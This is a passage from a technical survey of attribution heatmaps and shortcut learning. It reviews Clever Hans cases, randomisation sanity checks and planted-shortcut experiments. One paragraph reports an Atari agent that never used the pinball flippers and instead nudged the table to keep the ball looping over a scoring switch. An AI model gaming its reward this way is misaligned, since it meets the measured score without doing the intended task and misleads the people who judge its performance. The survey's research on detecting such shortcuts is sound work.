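This is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If the links connect all the maps, every map must have the same number, and *L* has exactly one eigenvalue equal to zero. If the maps fall into three groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, and *L* has exactly three eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so these eigenvalues are only close to zero. The program looks for the *eigengap*, where the eigenvalues jump from very small to clearly larger, and the number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of *L* so that they could compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

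SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of horse riding. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. SpRAy compares where the scores lie, so it separated maps that highlighted the same tag in different places, and a person had to see that these two groups belonged together. Clustering the photographs instead of the maps gave a single group, probably because the tag covers so few pixels. The network's maps also formed a single group.

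The researchers then used SpRAy to find a shortcut in the network, which had looked sound on the horse pictures. The network accepts only square images, so they had shrunk each photograph and filled the empty strips by repeating its edge pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this usually produces smooth blue strips at the top and bottom. One group of aeroplane heatmaps had high scores on these strips. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

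They tested the suspicion by making the pictures square in five other ways. They filled the strips with a mirror image of the photograph, sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise, or they cropped the photograph to a square. On average, all five lowered the "aeroplane" score of aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random plain colour did. Noisy strips might have lowered the score simply because they are unusual, but that wouldn't explain why blue strips lowered it less than strips of another plain colour.

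The researchers also ran the test in reverse, on about 4,700 pictures without aeroplanes. Plain strips of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score, while mirrored strips, noise and cropping lowered it. Strips at the top and bottom had more effect than strips at the sides, which fits the way people photograph aeroplanes. This evidence is in one respect better than the Ferrari evidence, because the results are averages over a whole test set rather than a few examples. But most of the relevance in aeroplane pictures still lay on the aeroplane, so the strips supported the right answer but were seldom the main reason for it.

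Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to networks that play Atari video games. One had learned to play Pinball better than people do. Its maps gave the flippers no relevance, and recordings of its games confirmed that it never used them. Instead, it nudged the table so that the ball passed back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would end the game after a few hard nudges. In Breakout, LRP and gradient maps disagreed about a network that had learned to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. LRP gave the tunnel a high score, while the gradient gave it none. The researchers preferred LRP because its maps were clearer. But both maps may have been correct, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change in the input, while LRP divides the output among the input pixels.

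### Wolves, huskies and snow

Another famous example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its makers built it to do so, which many retellings leave out. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. They therefore knew what the classifier relied on before they made any map, and wanted to find out whether people could work it out.

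The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

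| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps evidently helped people notice the snow. But the study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway. Almost half of them had suspected it from the model's answers alone. The two misclassified photographs were good clues because each showed an animal against the "wrong" background. A developer whose model uses a shortcut that causes no errors in the test data would have no such clues.

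The paper also describes an experiment closer to a developer's problem. The researchers trained a text classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, using internet newsgroup posts in which clues such as authors' names and message headers reveal the answer. They trained a second version after removing many of these words by hand. The first version was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same subjects, which lacked the newsgroup clues (57.3% against 69.0%). A developer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. When online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both versions, they were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. A simpler explanation method also worked, though LIME did better.

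In a follow-up, workers marked words in the explanations that they thought the classifier shouldn't use, and the researchers deleted these words and retrained it. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and after three rounds accuracy on the web pages improved. The workers had never seen these pages, so the pages provided an independent test of their judgements about which words to delete.

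*LIMEtree* (2020) raises a problem with LIME maps of snow. LIME usually covers a region of a photograph with the region's average colour. The average colour of a patch of snow is off-white, which still looks like snow, so covering it may barely change the classifier's output. The map can change when LIME uses black instead. *LIMEtree* concludes that the importance of the snow in a husky photograph is doubtful. However, its experiments used a general classifier with many categories, not the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. The evidence that their classifier relied on snow is how they chose its training photographs and how it classified the 60 others, and neither depends on the covering colour.

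### Models trained without labels

Many recent classifiers have two parts. The first, a large model trained without task labels, turns each image into a list of numbers called a *representation*. The second, a small classifier, is trained on these representations for a particular task. A shortcut in the first part can affect every classifier built on it. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shortcuts. The measurements below come from its 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.

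A representation has no class score to explain, so BiLRP explains the similarity of two images, measured as the dot product of their representations. It makes an LRP map of each number in the representation for both images. For each number, it multiplies the score of every part of the first image by the score of every part of the second, then adds up each pair's products over all the numbers. The output shows which pairs of parts make the two images similar.

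In the medical case, the researchers trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They combined 2,597 X-rays that one American institution had collected before the pandemic with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. The classifier used representations from PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. The classifier's accuracy on the test set, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. On the GitHub images alone, it was 75.2%, and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged rose from 14% to 40%, though the exact figure is uncertain because the 40% is 10 of only 25 images. Using BiLRP, they found that X-rays of COVID-19 patients resembled each other mainly because of text printed on the images.

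The classifier handled one hospital's images much better than the mixed GitHub collection, but this does not show that the printed text was the cause, because the sources may differ in other ways. The evidence that the classifier used the text comes from the maps. The researchers did a more direct test on ordinary photographs. In two pictures of garbage trucks, maps of the general image model CLIP highlighted a logo in the corner, while maps of two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, highlighted the trucks. The researchers pasted a logo onto every picture in a test of eight kinds of truck. They also tested the models on 16 kinds of fish, where maps of all three highlighted the people holding the fish. They did not edit the fish pictures, but kept only those with people in them and balanced the numbers of each fish. The table gives the accuracy of the three models and of an ordinary supervised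 network.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck experiment has the best design of these cases. All four models had the same network architecture but were trained differently. The heatmaps suggested that a logo would affect CLIP but not SimCLR or Barlow Twins. On pictures with logos, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, while the accuracy of the other two hardly changed. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy on these pictures rose back to 85.0%. The fish results are harder to interpret. The ordinary network also lost accuracy on pictures with people, by 2 points, so those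 pictures may just be somewhat harder, and only the larger losses of SimCLR and Barlow Twins suggest a shortcut.

The program in the industrial case looks for manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones, and flags the product if the difference is large. On five kinds of product, it had an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of flagged products that have defects with the share of defective products that the program flags, and 1 is perfect. LRP maps assigned most of the relevance to the defects but a good deal to the background. The researchers then extended LRP to divide the relevance by fineness of detail as well as by position, and found that the background relevance came mostly from very fine detail, which has nothing to do with defects.

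They tested this by replacing the crude method of shrinking the photographs with one that smooths out fine detail. The images improved, but the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Smoothing lowered the difference scores of all the products, so some of the loss may come from a threshold that no longer suited them. When the researchers added a blurring step to the program, it scored 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one, which showed that it had not needed the fine detail to find the defects.

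### What the published cases leave out

Researchers publish a map when it leads to something interesting. If they edit out a strange highlight and the classifier's answer stays the same, they have no discovery to report. The published cases are therefore selected successes, and they don't show how often a suspicious highlight turns out to be a real shortcut. To estimate that, researchers would have to edit every suspicious region in a fixed sample of maps and count the failures too. The cases are also less independent than they look, because Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the developers of LRP, is an author of the papers on boats, on horses and on models trained without labels.

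Some published cases rely on heatmaps without testing edited images. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained a detector of unusual images with the PASCAL VOC horses as the unusual class. Its maps highlighted the source tags in some pictures, and bars and fences in others, which the researchers present as a Clever Hans effect. Their evidence is stronger than in most such cases because the detector's score is the sum of the values in its map, so a high value on the tag raises the score. Still, the map does not show how much the score would fall without the tag, since the patch of grass behind it would also get some value.

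Most of the cues in these cases are easy to see in a heatmap. A tag, a logo or a blue strip has a definite place in the picture, and a person can recognise it at a glance. An exception was the fine detail in the industrial photographs, which was spread over the whole background. An ordinary pixel map showed only that the background mattered somehow. A shortcut like the overall brightness of a hospital's X-rays would be equally hard to see, so these cases may make heatmaps seem better at finding shortcuts than they generally are.

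A highlighted tag is better evidence that a classifier relies on the tag if the map of a classifier that ignores it leaves it blank. The best control would be a second classifier that differs only in having been trained on pictures without tags. Of these cases, only the newsgroup experiment compared a classifier with a cleaned copy of itself. Without such a control, a study can't rule out that a map highlights a watermark simply because the mark has sharp edges and stands out. Researchers tested this possibility in 2026 with watermarks that do not predict the class.

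## Randomisation tests of attribution maps

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on the classifier at all. They computed maps of the same images for networks that had learned to recognise objects and for networks that had learned nothing useful, then measured how similar the two sets of maps were. If a method gives nearly the same map in both cases, it can't help a developer find out what the trained network has learned.

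### The two tests

The *model randomisation test* replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and computes a new map after each replacement until the whole network is random. A second version randomises each layer separately, leaving all the others as trained. The map should change, as it does for a linear classifier. If the score is *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*, the gradient map is (*w₁*, *w₂*), so new weights always give a new map.

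The *data randomisation test* compares a method's attribution maps for a network trained on correct labels with its maps for one trained on shuffled labels. The researchers shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until its predictions matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training pictures. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a method gives the same map of a CT scan whether the network was trained on the real diagnoses or on randomly assigned ones, that map can't explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

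For photographs, the researchers used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one (in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer). They trained both small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They used only these small networks for the test with shuffled labels. They compared the maps using four measures.

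| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Signed rank correlation | The order of the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive |
| Rank correlation of absolute values | The order of the pixels by size of score, whatever the sign |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Average level, contrast and pattern within small windows |
| Correlation of histograms of gradients (HOG) | The directions of the edges in each part of the map |

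All four measures equal 1 for identical maps. To establish what counts as a low value, the researchers compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four were almost exactly 0.

### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised, and so did the maps of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. In one example, the researchers took a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand and replaced all its weights with random numbers. The Guided Backpropagation maps of the same X-ray before and after the replacement were virtually indistinguishable.

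With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone who saw only the shuffled-label map might well have found it convincing.

Whether Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps on the Inception network stayed about as similar to the originals after randomisation as those of the two guided methods. Grad-CAM therefore passes only on the other comparisons, though SSIM may be poor at distinguishing between smooth, coarse maps like those Grad-CAM produces.

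Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no training data and no classifier, but its output closely resembled some attribution maps, especially those of Guided Backpropagation. Edges often coincide with the outline of the object, so a viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the bird in a photo sees the bird's outline in the map and takes it as confirmation.

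"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also explains why edges can appear in the map of an untrained network. Take a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. Each pixel affects nine ReLUs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to those that are on. In a uniform area, all nine ReLUs receive the same input, so they are all on or all off, and every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient is different. The map therefore traces edges whatever the nine weights are. A source tag is full of edges, so its outline can show up in a map for this reason alone.

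### Integrated Gradients and the sign of the scores

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, and SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values all stayed fairly high. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Roughly the same pixels still had large scores, but whether they counted for or against the class was now random.

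The paper includes the signed comparison partly because of an earlier dispute. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues had reported that explanation methods give similar results for trained networks and networks with random weights. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed this finding to two choices in the analysis. Both had helped invent Integrated Gradients, so they had a stake in the answer, but anyone can check their argument.

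The first choice was to take absolute values, and the second was to include the black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black, and with a black baseline those pixels get a score of exactly zero from any network. Rank correlation counts these shared zeros as agreement. Two lists of random positive numbers with zeros in the same half of their positions already have a rank correlation above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. It then stayed there because the formula multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's own value, which doesn't change. They multiplied the digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the picture alone. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

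They did not claim to have shown that such maps are trustworthy, and they agreed that people look at pictures rather than correlations. A single-colour heatmap can still mislead because it hides the signs. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a shortcut such as a white watermark on a dark photograph will tend to stand out in the map even if the network's weights are random.

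Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of this factor by leaving it out. On an Inception network, the maps without it looked random once randomisation reached the third layer from the top, and their SSIM was about half that of the full method. They also ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify sentences as positive or negative. Its maps became dissimilar with or without the factor, and the median cosine similarity (a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction) was close to zero.

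They attribute the difference to how people use the method on text. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the user adds up the scores of these numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel, and the list has no visible shape that could survive randomisation as the outline of a bird can. The same formula can therefore fail a visual comparison on photographs and pass it on sentences.

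### Noise gets the best score

Both high and low similarity can thus be artefacts. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noisy maps score well on these measures. Several of these researchers helped to develop LRP, some versions of which do badly in the model randomisation test, but their argument about noise is mathematical and does not depend on whose method benefits.

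SSIM multiplies two factors, of which the first compares average levels. The second compares patterns:

[2 × cov(A, B) + C] / [var(A) + var(B) + C]

Here *A* and *B* are the same small patch in the two maps, cov is their covariance, var is the variance of each, and *C* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and only *C* remains in the numerator, so the result is close to 0. This is the lowest possible value for pairs of maps whose covariance is not negative. A method that ignored the classifier and drew new random dots each time would therefore get the best score. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation. Adebayo and colleagues had already found these near-zero values for noise in their calibration.

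A simple case shows how noise can hide a failure. Suppose that a method draws a fixed pattern, such as the edges of the image, whatever the network, and adds noise that differs from one network to the next. The correlation between its maps for two networks is

var(pattern) / [var(pattern) + var(noise)]

Without noise, the correlation is 1, and the method clearly fails the randomisation test. If the noise has nine times the variance of the pattern, the correlation is 0.1, and the method seems to pass easily, although it provides no more information about the network.

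Binder and colleagues think this partly explains why gradients do well, since the gradients of deep ReLU networks look statistically like noise. A speckled gradient map is still correct, because each value is the exact effect of a tiny change to one pixel. But the similarity score can't distinguish a map that changed because the network now uses other parts of the picture from one that any change of weights would have scrambled.

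### The choice of task and network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the similarity between maps of trained and random networks can come from the task. An MNIST picture contains one digit on a black background, and the label depends only on the digit. A good map for the trained network should therefore highlight the digit. A random network also responds mostly to the digit, since there is nothing else in the picture, so a good map of it may highlight the digit too. ImageNet photographs, which usually have a single object near the centre, may have the same problem.

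Yona and Greenfeld described the comparison between a trained network's maps and a random network's maps as confounded by the task, which determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to compare the maps. To separate these effects, they designed tasks for which the trained and random networks should use different parts of the image.

- In the first, they deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones.
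- In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- In the third, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two came from the five categories that decided the label, and the network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

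Guided Backpropagation passed on all three. On the same picture, its map highlighted the added shape for the network that named shapes and the digit for the network that named digits. For the pair of photographs, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of one without the additional training highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient did equally well. The evidence is example maps compared by eye, the kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues warned against, but in these examples the right answer was known beforehand.

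These results show that Guided Backpropagation is not just an edge detector, because an edge detector would also mark the baboon, but the method still failed on the hand X-rays. A developer looking at a single map cannot tell whether the method depends on the network for that kind of image.

The results of the model randomisation test also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three object detectors, which find objects in photographs and draw boxes around them. They scored the changes in the maps of 15 images by eye, on criteria such as whether the map of the random network looked like the output of an edge detector. The scores differed more between networks than between methods. For the detector EfficientDet-D0, all four methods they tried got the top score, including Guided Backpropagation.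 Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to the ordinary gradient. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, produced a checkerboard pattern in its maps after randomisation. The checkerboard gave these maps high SSIM similarity scores, even where the important pixels had moved.

### Random layers on top of trained ones

Adebayo and colleagues randomised from the top down, and Binder and colleagues argue that this leaves much of the network's computation intact. Write the network as

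f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the lower layers, which still have their trained weights, and *g* for the upper layers, which are now random. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake in the background, then no choice of *g* can make the score depend on the lake. A faithful map must therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation, and the two maps will be alike in that respect.

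They randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, another ImageNet network, and repeated this with five sets of random weights. The LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish, a golf ball and its flagstick, and still gave little importance to the lake and the grass. The maps of layer 12 already had much the same pattern.

Strong responses also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose that a unit receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in the first is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Binder and colleagues prove that if the weights are random with an average of zero, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the strong one. The parts of the image that excite the lower layers most will therefore usually dominate the output of a random upper layer. Some networks also have *skip connections*, which add a layer's input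 to its output. When the researchers randomised single layers of such a network, the class scores before and after were still correlated.

The argument explains why a faithful map may change only partly. The map should still change noticeably, because the top weights determine how the network distinguishes classes. The scores for "cat" and "dog" come from the same φ and differ only in *g*.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions to explain one image's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The two maps were almost identical. Maps from several other methods that change the rules of backpropagation, including Deep Taylor Decomposition, which is closely related to LRP, also did not depend on the upper layers. DeepLIFT was the only method of this type they tested whose maps did depend on those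 layers.

The cause is repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries. Each layer of the backward pass multiplies the relevance scores by such a matrix, which brings scores from different starting points closer to the same proportions. For example, if each layer turns the scores (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*), and two classes start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), their scores after three layers are (14, 13) and (13, 14).

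| | Start | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 4) | (14, 13) |
| Second class | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 5) | (13, 14) |

After three layers, the two maps are nearly the same, although their starting points were unrelated. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long enough chain of such matrices leaves only one possible pattern, which the upper layers can scale but not otherwise change. Their result does not apply to ε-LRP, which equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. Whether LRP maps can differ between classes therefore depends on the rule. The study of the horse photographs used different LRP rules for its two classifiers, so this is another reason to trust the Ferrari test more than the maps.

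### An occlusion test reverses the ranking

Binder and colleagues also ranked the methods by blurring parts of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measuring the effect on three networks. In each photograph, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest scores in the attribution map, one after another. The class score should fall quickly if the highest-scoring regions are the ones that matter. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better in this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The order was reversed in the model randomisation test.

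Neither ranking is conclusive, because blurred regions make a photograph unlike those in the training data, and a network with random upper layers is unlike any used in practice. Binder and colleagues prefer the occlusion measure because it at least uses the trained network unchanged. Some of them had helped develop this kind of measure, and it favours the methods that they developed.

A method could do well on the occlusion test and badly on the randomisation test without contradiction. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) give a reason in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. Guided Backpropagation and the positive version of LRP both drop negative terms during the backward pass. In a network with one layer of many random units, the units that an image activates are those whose weights point roughly in the direction of the image. When only those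 weights are added, with positive coefficients, their components perpendicular to the image cancel. The sum therefore points in the direction of the image, and the random network's map is approximately a copy of it.

By the same reasoning, the map for a trained network shows the parts of the picture that activate the units in use. Covering these parts badly disrupts the network, so the map does well on the occlusion test. However, the map shows what information passes through the network, not how much each part adds to the score of a particular class. If Zheng and colleagues are right, such a map could show that a watermark reaches the upper layers without showing whether those layers use it to predict "horse".

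### Repaired versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the model randomisation test. They first compared randomising layers from the top and from the bottom in two ImageNet networks. In both orders, accuracy fell to chance after the first layer was randomised. But the maps changed faster when randomisation started from the bottom, and the gaps between methods were smaller. Guided Backpropagation and the positive version of LRP, which had seemed almost independent of the weights, now clearly responded to them. Both orders end with the same fully randomised network, so their results can differ only at the steps in between.

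They also proposed two new versions of the test. *Smooth MPRT* (model parameter randomisation test) averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of each image before the comparison, so that noise does less to improve a method's score. With this averaging, gradient maps from before and after randomisation were considerably more similar, while the similarity for Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between methods on VGG-16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM, so noise accounts for a small part of the gap.

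*Efficient MPRT* does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is, using the entropy of a histogram of its scores, and computes

(entropy after randomisation − entropy before) / entropy before

This version of the test is based on the idea that a random network has no clear reasons for its output, so a faithful map should become less orderly when the network is randomised. It ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. The control maps, made of random numbers, scored lower than in the original test, but in some settings ε-LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

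The entropy measure also has a weakness, because a histogram records how many pixels have each score but not where they are. If randomisation moved a highlight from the horse to the sky, the entropy could stay the same, and the method would be scored as if its map had not changed.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each version of the test behaves under small disturbances to the images or the weights, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The repaired versions usually did better than the original, but all scores lay between about 0.5 and 0.75. Every attribution method they tried changed to some degree, and they conclude that all of them pass if the only requirement is that the weights have some effect.

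The result of a randomisation test still depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own maps as part of its computation. The cosine similarity between its maps before and after complete randomisation was 0.963, which by itself would suggest a clear failure. But the top tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10, and the rank correlation of the patches was negative. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and fairly even, even if they rank the patches differently. Overlap is more useful for finding shortcuts, because people mostly look at the brightest patches.

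Some researchers still use the score to rank methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' objections and treats the test as an additional diagnostic, but it randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and describes the version of its method with the least similar maps as the best. Binder and colleagues had recommended using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, because beyond that a lower score may just mean more noise.

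### What a pass and a failure mean

An unchanged map counts against an attribution method only if the two networks process the image differently. MNIST images may not meet this condition, because they contain nothing but the digit. The comparison must also keep the signs of the scores and leave out pixels whose score the method's formula fixes regardless of the network. When these conditions hold, an unchanged map is firm evidence against the method. If the map is the same for a network that uses a tag and for one that doesn't, it can't be used to tell them apart.

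A changed map proves much less. A program could add up all the weights of a network, use the total to start a random number generator, and display the resulting dots as a heatmap. Any change to the weights changes every dot, so the program passes both tests, but its maps contain no information about the image. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be informative.

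A real method can fail in the same way. In a photograph with both a horse and a watermark, the gradient of min(1, *h* + *w*) is zero for the watermark, although the watermark alone is enough for a full horse score. Randomising the weights would normally change the gradient, so the method would pass the randomisation test.

Both tests compare a working network with one that can't do the task, but a developer needs to distinguish two working networks, one of which relies on a tag. To test whether maps can do that, experimenters have to build the shortcut into the training data.

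## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may rely on almost anything in them, so nobody can be certain whether its attribution maps are right. Experimenters get around this by planting a shortcut, a cue such as a hospital tag that they add to the training pictures of one class. Because they know what the cue is and where it lies, they know which pixels a good map should highlight. They can also train a second classifier on the same pictures without the cue, a control that most of the published discoveries lacked.

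Yang (2019) built an early test of this kind in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* and found that some methods tend to give high scores to features that matter little. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) objected in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the networks in such tests may not have needed the planted feature, and so may not have used it. In a 2020 experiment, for example, every dog had one kind of background and every bird another, and the experimenters expected a correct map to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures was accurate from the background alone, but also from the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

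### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked whether their networks relied on a planted cue before they judged any attribution map. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. They planted one of three cues in the images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, that class was children who had not reached puberty.

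For each network and cue they estimated a *spurious score*. They took images without the cue that the network placed in some other class, added the cue, and counted how many moved:

spurious score = share of these images that move into the cue's class when the cue is added

A network counted as "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

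They then compared maps using SSIM. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. They tested three situations.

- **The developer knows the cue.** The developer computes a spurious network's map for an image with the tag. The researchers compared this map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, so a high value is good.
- **The developer does not know the cue** and looks only at images without it. The researchers compared a spurious network's maps of such images with a normal network's. If the maps are alike, nothing in them can warn the developer.
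- **The network ignores the cue**, but the developer looks at an image that contains it. The researchers compared the normal network's map with the ideal map of the tag and with the spurious network's map. High values mean a risk of false alarms.

The table gives the results for the tag on the hand X-rays.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
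| Known cue: spurious network's map and the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue: the two networks' maps of untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: the two networks' maps of tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm: normal network's map and the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but the maps of networks that ignored the tag resembled it too. The gap between the first and last rows is only 0.09 to 0.21. On the dog photographs it nearly vanished, and for the plain gradient it reversed, with a similarity to the tag of 0.71 when the network relied on it and 0.76 when it did not. A developer who sees a highlighted tag in a single map can therefore conclude little about whether the network relies on it. Guided Backpropagation came closest to the ideal map but also produced the most false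 alarms, as one might expect, since its maps barely changed in the 2018 randomisation tests.

SSIM probably overstates the false alarms somewhat. It equals 1 wherever both maps are blank, as they may be over the black surroundings of a hand, so two maps can be moderately similar even if one of them is blank over the tag. Comparing the maps only over the tag's pixels would show how much of the 0.46 to 0.61 comes from the tag.

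The figures for the unknown cue are also hard to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning, yet for three of the four methods the similarity between the two networks' maps was below 0.4, so the maps did differ. A developer has no normal network to compare with, though, and gradient maps differ between any two networks. To know whether 0.37 has anything to do with the tag, we would need the similarity between the maps of two normal networks trained from different starting weights.

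No method reliably found the blur, even when the developer was assumed to know about it. The similarity between the spurious networks' maps and the ideal map was 0.13 to 0.21 for hands, 0.13 to 0.31 for knees and 0.29 to 0.35 for dogs. An appendix table that seems to make the same comparison for hands under another name gives 0.49 to 0.92, which is difficult to reconcile with the lower figures. The low figures are plausible because a blurred background has no outline for a map to trace.

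### Concepts and influential training images

The same study tested TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept rather than to individual pixels. The user defines the concept with example images.

1. The user collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and others that do not.
2. A program runs them all through the network and records the activations *h* of one layer.
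3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights form a vector *v* that points from "no tag" towards "tag".
4. For each image of a class, it computes how fast the class score *f* rises as the activations move a little way in that direction: sensitivity = ∇ₕ*f* · *v*.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive.

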